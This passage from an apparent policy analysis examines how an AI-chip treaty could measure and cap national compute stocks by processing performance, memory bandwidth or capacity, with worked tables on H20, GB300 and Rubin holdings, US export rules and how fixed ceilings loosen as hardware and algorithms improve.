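| Huawei Ascend 910C | 124,000 to 132,000 | 63,000 | 105,000 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 40,000 | 29,000 | 42,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (one GPU) | 11,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 |

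A limit on either memory capacity or bandwidth would address the H20. The two limits differ most for AMD and Huawei, whose chips carry a lot of memory for their processing speed. A capacity limit would halve the number of 910Cs that China could hold, while a bandwidth limit would cut it by about a fifth. China would therefore have a clear reason to prefer a bandwidth limit, as would AMD.

Memory capacity is easier to check than bandwidth because it is set by the number and type of memory stacks in the package, and an owner can't change it with a software setting. Bandwidth also depends on how fast the memory runs, so a maker could sell a chip with its memory slowed down and let the buyer restore the speed later. The treaty would therefore have to define bandwidth as the maximum the hardware can reach.

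Owners can weaken a limit on memory capacity by adding memory outside the package. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 agent sessions on a server with eight B300s for eight hours at a time. When they moved older caches to a shared store of solid-state drives, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens as it did with HBM alone. Without the store, 60 per cent of the work of processing input was recalculating results that the chips had already produced but had no room to keep.

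Outside storage can't fully replace HBM. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s relying on ordinary server memory became unreasonably slow to respond as users were added. The weights also have to stay in fast memory, because the chip reads them for every token. But a limit on HBM capacity would still push owners towards outside storage, and they could buy as much of it as they liked, whereas nobody can add HBM bandwidth to a finished chip.

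A treaty that limits memory capacity must also define which memory counts as the chip's. NVIDIA advertises 37 terabytes of "fast memory" for a GB300 rack, but 17 of those are attached to the CPUs and 20 to the GPUs. Counting all of it would nearly double the rack's rating.

Memory bandwidth is better than capacity for limiting inference, because it determines how fast chips can generate text and owners can't easily add more. Capacity suits MIRI's purpose better, because MIRI is concerned with training on small groups of chips, and a group's memory has to hold both the model and the adjustments being calculated. Capacity would also be easier for inspectors to verify when they visit a small site.

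### Chips that keep data on the die

Some chips do without HBM and keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory used for caches, on the same silicon as the processing units. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, counts two such designs, Cerebras's wafer-sized processor and Groq's LPU, among the few that have achieved real deployment. Cerebras processors now serve OpenAI's models. NVIDIA took over much of Groq's team in a $20 billion deal, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that a rack of NVIDIA's Groq 3 chips is in production.

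SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so chips that rely on it have very high memory bandwidth and little capacity. Cerebras advertises 44 gigabytes of memory and 21,000 terabytes per second for its WSE-3. One WSE-3 counts as 0.55 H100s by memory capacity, nearly 6,300 by memory bandwidth and 63 by advertised 16-bit speed.

Groq's first chip is an even more awkward case because it has high bandwidth but very little memory. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* gives its bandwidth as 80 terabytes per second and says a 70-gigabyte model is about 300 times the size of its memory, which implies a capacity of roughly 230 megabytes. One chip therefore has as much bandwidth as 24 H100s, but it takes about 350 chips to match the memory capacity of one H100. Holding the 70-gigabyte model takes around 300 chips, which would use up as much of a bandwidth ceiling as 7,000 H100s.

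The bandwidth figure is misleading because such a chip reads memory so fast that its speed is limited by arithmetic or by the links between the hundreds of chips that share a model. Arithmetic speed is therefore the fairest of the three measures for these designs. A bandwidth ceiling could count only memory outside the compute dies, so that Groq and Cerebras chips would be subject only to the arithmetic limit. If the ceiling covered only HBM and there were no arithmetic limit, these chips would not count at all.

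### Memory beside TPP

A limit on memory bandwidth alone would fail for ordinary chips as well. For each terabyte per second of bandwidth, an H20 does 74 trillion 8-bit operations a second, an H100 does 591 trillion and a Rubin GPU does 795 trillion. Under a ceiling of 335,000 terabytes per second, a country that bought only Rubin GPUs would have 11 times the training speed of one that bought only H20s. Chipmakers could widen that gap by designing chips with high processing performance and modest memory bandwidth, which would suit some training work well.

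A TPP limit alone would leave memory bandwidth unlimited, as US rules did when NVIDIA designed the H20. Memory-heavy chips like the H20 could become common under such a treaty, though they are now unusual. The other seven chips in the earlier table of unregistered groups fall between 412 and 795 trillion operations for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, less than a factor of two apart. The bandwidth limit is partly meant to remove the reason for making memory-heavy chips, and if it succeeds, it will rarely be the stricter of the two limits.

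The two limits should therefore apply together, as they do for individual chips in the US rule of January 2026. For a ceiling on a whole stock, the conversion table needs another column for each chip's peak bandwidth to memory outside its compute dies. A country with a ceiling of 100,000 H100s would have to keep its total performance rating below 1.58 billion and its total bandwidth below 335,000 terabytes per second. It could hold at most 84,000 H20s or 40,000 GB300s.

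The larger limit on bandwidth would not capture the gain from joining 72 chips in one group. Drafters could give chips in large groups a higher rating, but a GPU's rating would then change whenever its owner rewired the rack, and inspectors would have to check the cabling. For a first treaty, it is probably better to accept the error and lower the ceiling to compensate.

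## Adding up a mixed stock of chips

Suppose Party A holds 100,000 NVIDIA GB300s, and Party B holds 300,000 H20s and 100,000 H100s. Officials list each party's chips by model and version and multiply the number of each by its rating in the conversion table. They then add the results and compare the total with the ceiling.

The table below does this for TPP and memory bandwidth. It rates the GB300 by its 8-bit speed.

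| Holding | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP (millions) | TB/s per chip | Total bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: GB300 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 4,000.0 | 8 | 800,000 |
| B: H20 | 300,000 | 2,368 | 710.4 | 4 | 1,200,000 |
| B: H100 | 100,000 | 15,832 | 1,583.2 | 3.35 | 335,000 |
| B: total | 400,000 | | 2,293.6 | | 1,535,000 |

The H20s make up three-quarters of B's chips and supply 78 per cent of its bandwidth, but only 31 per cent of its TPP.

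A's 4 billion TPP divided by 15,832 is 252,653 H100-equivalents. If officials first rounded each GB300 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000, and A would gain room for about 1,050 more GB300s.

### Which party is over the ceiling

Suppose the treaty allows each party as much as 300,000 H100s would provide, in whichever unit the drafters choose.

| Unit | Ceiling | Party A | Party B | Over the ceiling |
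|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | B |
| TPP, GB300 at 8 bits (billions) | 4.75 | 4.00 | 2.29 | Neither |
| TPP, GB300 at 4 bits (billions) | 4.75 | 6.00 | 2.29 | A |
| H100-equivalents, GB300 at 8 bits | 300,000 | 252,653 | 144,871 | Neither |
| H100-equivalents, GB300 at 4 bits | 300,000 | 378,979 | 144,871 | A |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,005,000 | 800,000 | 1,535,000 | B |
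| Memory capacity (million GB) | 24.0 | 27.8 | 36.8 | Both |

B has four times as many chips as A and nearly twice the bandwidth, but only 57 per cent of A's TPP, or 38 per cent if the GB300's 4-bit speed counts. The last column contains every possible verdict, even though every row has the same two stocks and a ceiling equal to 300,000 H100s.

B would have to give up 132,500 H20s under the bandwidth ceiling, and A would have to give up about 20,800 GB300s under the TPP ceiling with 4-bit speed included. Each party could therefore predict, before negotiations began, which unit suits it, and A would resist 4-bit ratings as firmly as B would resist a limit on bandwidth.

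### Whose total a chip belongs to

The sum also needs a rule that assigns each chip to one party, which is difficult when one company owns a chip and another uses it. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a data centre in Norway run by the British company Nscale. Nscale's customer was a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance. Norway, Britain, Singapore and China could each argue that the chips should count towards another country's total.

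Counting chips by owner is simpler than counting them by user, because ownership changes less often, whereas someone can rent a chip for an hour. But under a count by owner, a party at its ceiling could rent as many more chips as it liked from other countries. If the treaty counted rented chips towards the user's total, it would also have to subtract them from the owner's to avoid counting them twice.

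Whether a ceiling on companies counts only the chips they own affects a large share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Several of them rent chips to AI developers. If only owned chips counted, a developer that rents all its chips could have a total of zero.

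### The US threshold of 12 million TPP

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 counts chips by user. Until then, US export controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting out computing power to customers who could not have bought the chips, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power, defined as an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

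The threshold of 12 million TPP leaves room for 757 H100s or 333 B200s. US law counts 4-bit speed, so a GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 and exactly 200 of them fit, fewer than the 216 in three standard racks. If the rule used the 8-bit rating, 300 would fit. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway have a TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold. They may still not need a licence, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of social media companies.

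A customer who used 757 H100s for 100 days of 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, but about 1 per cent of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI once estimated for the largest runs.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 750 H100s in each of ten linked data centres, its total is 119 million TPP, almost ten times the threshold, but if the sites are not linked, each is just below it. This distinction makes more sense for training than for inference, since ten separate sites can answer as many users' requests as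 one large one.

The wording also affects how to count several Chinese customers at one data centre. Wiley's alert describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each used 500 H100s at one site, each would have about 8 million TPP and all ten together about 79 million. A treaty would have to specify whether its limit applies to each customer or to their combined total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting by 19 January 2027 on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites.

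The rule also excludes chips that US law does not classify as advanced. Party B's H20s fall just short of that classification, so they might add nothing to a total under this rule.

### What a plain sum leaves out

The sum of the ratings is a stock's combined speed only if all its chips can work together at full speed, and in a mixed stock they may not. In a typical large training run, each chip processes part of a batch of data, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next batch. If every chip gets an equal part, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Party B's 400,000 chips would then all work at the H20's 8-bit speed of 296 TFLOP/s, for a total of 118 million TFLOP/s. Its H100s alone would reach 198 million, so adding the H20s would slow the run down.

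B's rated 8-bit speed is 287 million TFLOP/s. To approach that speed in a single run, its engineers would have to give each H100 nearly seven times as much work as each H20 and connect two very different groups of chips. If the engineers used only the H100s, B would have 40 per cent of A's speed for a single run, although its rated speed is 57 per cent of A's. The H20s would still be useful for separate work, such as serving users.

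Much older chips are harder to use in a large training run. IFP estimates that developers have used each recent generation to train frontier models for roughly four years. Its figures for eight-chip servers show one reason to switch to newer chips. A server with V100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, has a TPP of about 16,000 and draws 3.5 kilowatts. A B300 server has a TPP of 288,000, based on its 8-bit speed, and draws 15.1 kilowatts. Eighteen V100 servers would therefore have about the same total TPP as one B300 server, but would use about four times as much electricity and would have to coordinate 144 chips instead of eight.

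Networks matter less for training than this might suggest. IFP says most training does not need the very large groups of tightly connected chips that Blackwell racks provide. It also thinks Chinese companies might be able to connect H200s in groups larger than eight, since NVIDIA once advertised equipment that joined 256 Hopper chips. A treaty that rated H200s lower because of their small groups might therefore be based on a weakness that owners could fix.

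The same goes for software. By McGuire's figures, 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would count as 80,000 H100-equivalents but do the work of 60,000 H100s. IFP attributes the shortfall to software that often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. China could reasonably ask for each 910C to count for a quarter less. But DeepSeek and other companies are working on Huawei's software, and if they eliminated the shortfall, the lower count would let China hold a third more computing power than the ceiling was meant to allow.

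Stored chips should count in full, even though they are not running. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter. It does not know the actual delay. On these figures, a ceiling that left out uninstalled chips would exclude about a fifth of the total, and an owner could install them within months of leaving the treaty.

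Spares should count too, since an owner can plug them in at any time. It is less clear whether broken chips should count. If 3 per cent of A's GB300s were broken and did not count, A could replace them with 3,000 working ones, or about 7,600 H100-equivalents. That would be fair if the old chips were beyond repair, but A could also declare chips broken and fix them later. The simplest rule is to count a chip from delivery until its owner destroys it in front of witnesses.

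With these rules, the total is an upper bound on what a party could do with its chips, and most parties will fall short of it, by different amounts. Drafters can allow for the average shortfall by setting a higher ceiling. Separate discounts for age, software and networks would track useful capacity better at first, but the parties would have to renegotiate them whenever an owner improved its systems.

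### Combining several measures

A treaty that limits both TPP and bandwidth needs a rule for combining the two totals. The most direct rule is to set a separate limit on each and require every party to stay within both. If each limit is equivalent to 300,000 H100s and the GB300 is rated at 8 bits, A complies because it uses 84 per cent of its TPP allowance and 80 per cent of its bandwidth allowance. B uses only 48 per cent of its TPP allowance but breaks the rule because it uses 153 per cent of its bandwidth allowance.

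Another rule is to take the higher of the two percentages, which is 84% for A and 153% for B. This always gives the same result as separate limits, because the higher figure is above 100% exactly when at least one limit is broken. It also gives each party a single score, which is easier to publish and to compare from year to year. The score doesn't show which limit a party is close to, so officials would still need both totals.

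A third possibility is a weighted index, which averages the two percentages. Then unused TPP can make up for excess bandwidth.

| Rule | A, GB300 at 8 bits | A, GB300 at 4 bits | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits (TPP; bandwidth) | 84%; 80%: complies | 126%; 80%: over | 48%; 153%: over |
| Higher of the two | 84%: complies | 126%: over | 153%: over |
| Index, half TPP and half bandwidth | 82%: complies | 103%: over | 101%: over |
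| Index, 60% TPP and 40% bandwidth | 82%: complies | 108%: over | 90%: complies |

With 8-bit ratings, B is over the limit if TPP has a weight of 50 per cent and under it if the weight is 51 per cent. There is no engineering reason to prefer one of these weights to the other, because the right weight depends on how much training and inference the party does. B would press for a higher weight on TPP, and the parties would be back to arguing over which of the two units should count.

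An index also allows a party to specialise. With equal weights, each H20 counts as 0.67 of an H100, so a party holding only H20s could have about 446,000 of them, with 78 per cent more total bandwidth than 300,000 H100s. Separate limits would restrict that party to about 251,000 H20s. Separate limits are the better choice for a ceiling meant to limit both training and inference.

Drafters could also use the higher of the two figures for each chip, then add them up. An H20 would count as 1.19 H100s because of its bandwidth, and one of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs as 8.84 because of its processing performance. Each model would then have one rating in a conversion table. The results for A and B would not change, but some mixed stocks would no longer comply. Thirty thousand Rubins and 80,000 H20s come to 277,000 H100-equivalents by TPP and 293,000 by bandwidth, so they comply with separate limits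 of 300,000. Counted chip by chip, they come to 361,000, which is over the limit. Because this method rates every chip on its stronger measure, it penalises owners who buy different chips for different jobs.

US export policy already combines conditions in the first way. The January rule on exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), adds a volume limit to the limits on each chip's TPP and bandwidth, and exporters must meet all three. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive. The volume limit needs no conversion table, because both figures count the same product.

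### Published totals for the United States and China

Analysts use the same arithmetic to compare real stocks. For xAI's Colossus data centre, IFP counted 200,000 Hopper chips at 1,979 TFLOP/s each and 30,000 GB200s at 5,000 TFLOP/s each. The total is 546 million TFLOP/s, or about 276,000 H100-equivalents, which agrees with McGuire's figure of about 275,000 H200s. Hoppers made up 87 per cent of the chips but 73 per cent of the processing performance.

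IFP made a similar calculation for all the Hopper and Blackwell chips installed worldwide by the end of 2025. It estimated 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s (an export version of the H100), 1.46 million H20s and 3.1 million Blackwells. Together they would provide 21.4 billion TFLOP/s at 8 bits. The H20s were 18 per cent of these chips but supplied only 2 per cent of the processing performance. They supplied 12 to 14 per cent of the memory bandwidth, depending on how many of the other Hoppers were H200s.

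IFP compared the computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China, measured by 8-bit speed. If American companies could make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, it would gain 49 times as much. An earlier IFP estimate, measured in TPP, was 31 times. It falls between the other two because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one.

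Unlimited exports of the H200 would cut the lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 times with 8-bit arithmetic, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times with 4-bit. Within each range, the result depends mainly on how many chips China wants to buy. IFP's text labels both ranges 4-bit, but the first must be 8-bit, since H200s have no 4-bit arithmetic and China would gain little from it. IFP assumed that a given Chinese budget would buy 70 per cent as much computing power in H200s as in Blackwells, and that, where factories were already at full capacity, making H200s for China would mean fewer Blackwells for the United States. Exports change the ratio far more than the number format does, which changes it by a factor of 2.3 at most.

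McGuire compared companies instead of countries, multiplying each chip's TPP by the number produced. Using generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, he estimated that the total processing performance of its output was about 5 per cent of NVIDIA's in 2025 and would fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. For 2025, he assumed that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, twice the highest public estimate, and that NVIDIA made 4.5 million chips. Reports suggested that 80 per cent of the NVIDIA chips were Blackwells.

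In a rough version of McGuire's sum, the result depends heavily on whether chips are given their 8-bit or 4-bit ratings. At a TPP of 12,800 each, the Ascends come to 10.2 billion. If all the Blackwells were GB300s and the rest H100s or H200s, NVIDIA's total would be 158 billion with 8-bit ratings and 230 billion with 4-bit ratings. Huawei's total would be 6.5 per cent of NVIDIA's with 8-bit ratings and 4.4 per cent with 4-bit ratings. McGuire says that his analysis leaves out the benefits of 4-bit and 8-bit formats. But he puts the best American chip at about five times Huawei's best, which fits the GB300's 4-bit rating of 60,000 much better than its 8-bit rating of 40,000, so his totals probably already include some of that benefit.

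Adding other manufacturers has a smaller effect. McGuire estimates that Google's chips would add 34 per cent to NVIDIA's total for 2025, and that chips from the Chinese company Cambricon could add 12 per cent to Huawei's. Including both lowers the Chinese share from 5 per cent to about 4. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a more recent comparison, also finds a roughly 25-fold gap between NVIDIA and Huawei.

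These figures are for production, but a ceiling would apply to holdings, where the gap is smaller. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at 9 to 1, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published two weeks later, at roughly 7 to 1. The gap in holdings is smaller partly because China has bought many American chips, including most of the H20s.

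Some analysts add up electrical power instead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China has about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power, measured in gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Measuring in gigawatts overstates the share of a country with older chips. By IFP's figures, a megawatt of B300 servers does about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations as a megawatt of older H200 servers.

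The uncertainty would matter if a treaty set ceilings in proportion to each country's existing stock. If the United States held 10 million H100-equivalents, a ratio of 7 to 1 would give China 1.43 million and a ratio of 9 to 1 would give it 1.11 million. The difference is larger than party A's entire stock.

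## What a fixed ceiling does as hardware improves

If a treaty never revises its ceiling, a ceiling on the number of chips allows more computing power as chips get faster. A ceiling on performance keeps the permitted computing power constant, and fewer chips are needed to reach it.

Let p(t) be the rating of the chip that owners buy in year t. If the treaty allows K chips of any model, an owner who fills the allowance with that chip has a rated capacity of K × p(t), which grows with each generation. If the treaty allows a total rating of C, rated capacity stays at C and the number of chips the owner may hold, C ÷ p(t), shrinks. In the table, both ceilings start at 100,000 H100s, and each chip's rating comes from its 8-bit speed.

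| Chip the owner buys | Ceiling of 100,000 chips: rated capacity (H100-equivalents) | Ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents: chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 253,000 | 39,580 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (one GPU) | 884,000 | 11,308 |

Chip counts and computing power can diverge within months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer models are faster.

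A fixed performance ceiling doesn't force anyone to scrap chips they already hold. An H100's rating doesn't change when faster chips come out, so a party that complied last year and has bought nothing since still complies. Fewer of the newer chips fit under the ceiling, but this affects only what the party can buy next. If it is already at the ceiling, it has to give up about five H100s for every two GB300s it adds.

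### Tighter and looser at once

Whether a fixed performance ceiling has become tighter depends on what it is compared with. The next table shows a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents over three years at recent growth rates.

| Comparison | Yearly change | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | None | 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Against a rival with no ceiling and an equal stock at the start | Rival's stock grows 2.6-fold | 6% of the rival's stock |
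| Against the largest training runs | Runs grow fivefold | 0.8% as large a share of a run as at the start |
| Cost of filling the ceiling | Performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold | 30% of the original cost |
| What training can achieve | Computation needed falls threefold | As much as 27 million H100-equivalents with the old algorithms |

The party falls far behind an unrestricted rival, but it can train much better models than it could at the start, and its chips cost less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the rates for training runs and performance per dollar. The 2.6-fold growth is Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock over one year, and MIRI cites the estimate of a threefold fall.

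These rates change over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but this may just reflect a lull between chip generations, as NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

The comparison with a rival matters most when a ceiling binds only one side. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. If a ceiling froze China's stock while the American stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the ratio would be 19 to 1 after a year and about 127 to 1 after three. Freezing both stocks would keep the ratio at 7 to 1, however much the chips improved.

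Demand is growing faster than supply even without a ceiling. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. At that pace, a ceiling that met all of a country's demand would meet about a tenth of it a year later if the country's chips and software stayed the same. The figure is a rough guide, since token counts mix large and small models, and cheaper tokens attract uses that nobody would have paid for before.

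As chips improve, a party can reach a fixed performance ceiling for less money. One million H100s at the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 each would have cost $31 billion. The same rated capacity takes 395,800 GB300s, which cost $11.5 billion at about $29,000 each. Performance per dollar improves in jumps. According to Epoch AI, it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A ceiling that only a few rich countries could afford to reach when the treaty was signed might restrict many more countries a few years later.

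As chips improve, the same rated capacity also takes up less space, which makes it easier to hide from inspectors. A secret stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers if it consisted of H100s, 55 racks if it consisted of GB300s, and 16 racks if it consisted of Rubin chips.

### The US quota of 790 million TPP

The US government came close to testing a fixed ceiling with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could generally obtain advanced chips. Applications to export to China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, which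 it could double by giving certain assurances to the US government.

The quota covered exports from 1 January 2025. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* calls the scheme a three-year roadmap, which would take it to the end of 2027, and gives no allocations for later years. BIS-approved companies received separate allowances that rose over time, but the country quota was a single number.

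Officials and lawyers described 790 million TPP as about 50,000 high-end chips. That was accurate for the H100, but US law counts 4-bit speed, so the same total equaled far fewer newer chips.

| Chip | TPP in US law | Chips within the quota | Combined 8-bit speed (million TFLOP/s) | Combined bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 49,899 | 98.8 | 167,000 |
| NVIDIA GB200 (one GPU) | 40,000 | 19,750 | 98.8 | 158,000 |
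| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 60,000 | 13,166 | 65.8 | 105,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (one GPU) | 140,000 | 5,642 | 98.7 | 124,000 |

A country that bought GB200s would have had 60 per cent fewer chips than one that bought H100s, but no less total 8-bit speed. With GB300s, it would also have had a third less 8-bit speed, because part of its quota would have gone to 4-bit performance. The exemption for small orders also covered fewer of the newer chips. Each customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year outside the quota, enough for 1,699 H100s but only 448 GB300s.

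Waiting for better chips would therefore not have increased a country's rated capacity, though it would under a limit on chip count. Waiting would probably have saved money. But a country that bought 49,899 H100s in 2025 would have had no quota left for Rubin chips in 2027, because BIS counted exports and planned to refuse licences once a quota was full. Under a ceiling on holdings, a country can make room for new chips by retiring old ones.

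The quota also shrank quickly relative to what others were building. In June 2025 xAI's Colossus, at about 276,000 H100-equivalents, was already 5.5 times the quota. By November 2026 the largest known data centre was Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 30 times the quota. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in the US to reach 3.7 million, or 74 times the quota for an entire country, by January 2028, just after the three years would have ended.

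Training runs were also outgrowing the quota. A country using its whole quota for 100 days of 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation could have done 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly seven times the training compute of the most advanced models of January 2025, which Perkins Coie put at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year for three years, they would reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the quota would supply about a twentieth of one. This may understate the growth, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, already more than the quota could have supplied in 100 days.

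A fixed quota also has to be divided among applicants. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicted that companies would apply for licences before their purchases were final, to secure a place. It also raised the question of how BIS would choose fairly among applicants when the remaining quota was too small for all of them. Both problems would have grown as demand outgrew the quota.

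The quota was never tested in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The remote-access rule of the same date also sets a fixed limit, 12 million TPP, which is enough for 757 H100s but only 85 Rubin GPUs, little more than one rack. Unless BIS raises the limit, almost any data centre that rents newer chips to a large Chinese customer will need a licence.

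### The same rating in old chips and new

Rated capacity can stay the same while useful capacity changes a great deal. For example, a party with a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, might first fill it with H100s and later replace them all with GB300s.

| | 1,000,000 H100s | 395,800 GB300s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (million TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | None |
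| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.17 | −5% |
| Memory capacity (million GB) | 80 | 110 | +38% |
| Modelled agent work (in H100s) | 1 million | 9.9 million | About tenfold |

The last row uses the estimate from Epoch AI's index that one GB300 can handle about 25 times as much agent work as an H100. By this measure, the Diffusion Rule's quota would also have loosened. A quota filled with GB300s instead of H100s would have provided a third less 8-bit speed but could have handled 6.6 times as much agent work.

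The tenfold gain depends on the type of work. In SemiAnalysis's test with DeepSeek R1, a B300 did only 1.6 to 3.7 times as much work as an H200. Rated by 8-bit speed, a B300 counts as 2.27 H200s. A party that replaced H200s with B300s and kept its total rating constant would do between 30 per cent less and 63 per cent more of that work.

A separate test makes a gain of around tenfold plausible for agents. The test, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at a required speed. In NVIDIA's best case, GB300 racks ran 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. If the racks, like B300 servers, do about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations per megawatt as H200 servers, they ran up to 13 times as many agents for the same rated 8-bit performance.

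The change has been slower across the world's whole stock of chips. In the year when agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold and computing power grew 2.6-fold, inference capacity per unit of rated speed grew about 1.8-fold. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about four years. The world's stock contains many kinds of chip, and a good part of it was already Blackwell when the year began, whereas the party in the example went straight from H100s to GB300s.

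A party at its ceiling would probably gain less than 1.8-fold in a year, because it can add new chips only by retiring old ones. For every 100 units of computing power in the world at the start of the year, manufacturers added 160, which provided 360 units of new inference capacity. The new chips therefore did about 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of rated speed as the existing stock. If a party replaced a fifth of its rated capacity with such chips each year, its capacity to run agents would rise by 25 per cent in the first year.

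Epoch AI's estimates differ on whether inference capacity would keep growing under a fixed ceiling on arithmetic speed. In May 2026 it estimated that the world's computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. When it modelled a fixed AI model running on those chips, capacity grew at about the same rate as computing power, for both short and long requests. On that estimate, a fixed ceiling on arithmetic speed would hold inference capacity roughly constant. Li's November estimate of 4.6-fold growth, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses the inference index, which also reflects memory and links between chips. It is the better guide for agents, because long sessions fill a chip's memory and large models have to run across many chips.

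A new generation can also make a ceiling tighter in practice, if chips' ratings rise faster than their real performance. Rubin's rated 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB300's, but NVIDIA reports gains of up to twofold on MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of how long systems take to train models to a set accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). If those gains are relative to the GB300, a party that exchanged 350,000 GB300s for 100,000 Rubins would keep the same total rating but lose at least 43 per cent of its training performance on those tests. NVIDIA expects its software to get more out of Rubin, so the loss may shrink.

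Koparkar reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation when running agents. A fixed ceiling in megawatts would therefore quickly come to allow much more of that work.

Owners can also get more from the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens, raises a system's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Most large providers probably use it already. An owner who adopted it late would, without buying a chip, gain nearly as much capacity per unit of rated speed as the world's stock gained in a year.

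### When better algorithms need less computation

Improvements in algorithms and training data allow parties to train more capable models under any fixed hardware ceiling, whatever its unit. By a 2024 estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. At the threefold rate, a party with one million H100-equivalents could after one year train a model that would previously have required three million. To keep the best possible model at the same level, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year, from one million H100-equivalents to about 37,000 after three years.

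The cost of running models has fallen faster still. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Arithmetic per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of the drop. Smaller models now do what larger ones did, and better software and competition between providers have probably also cut prices.

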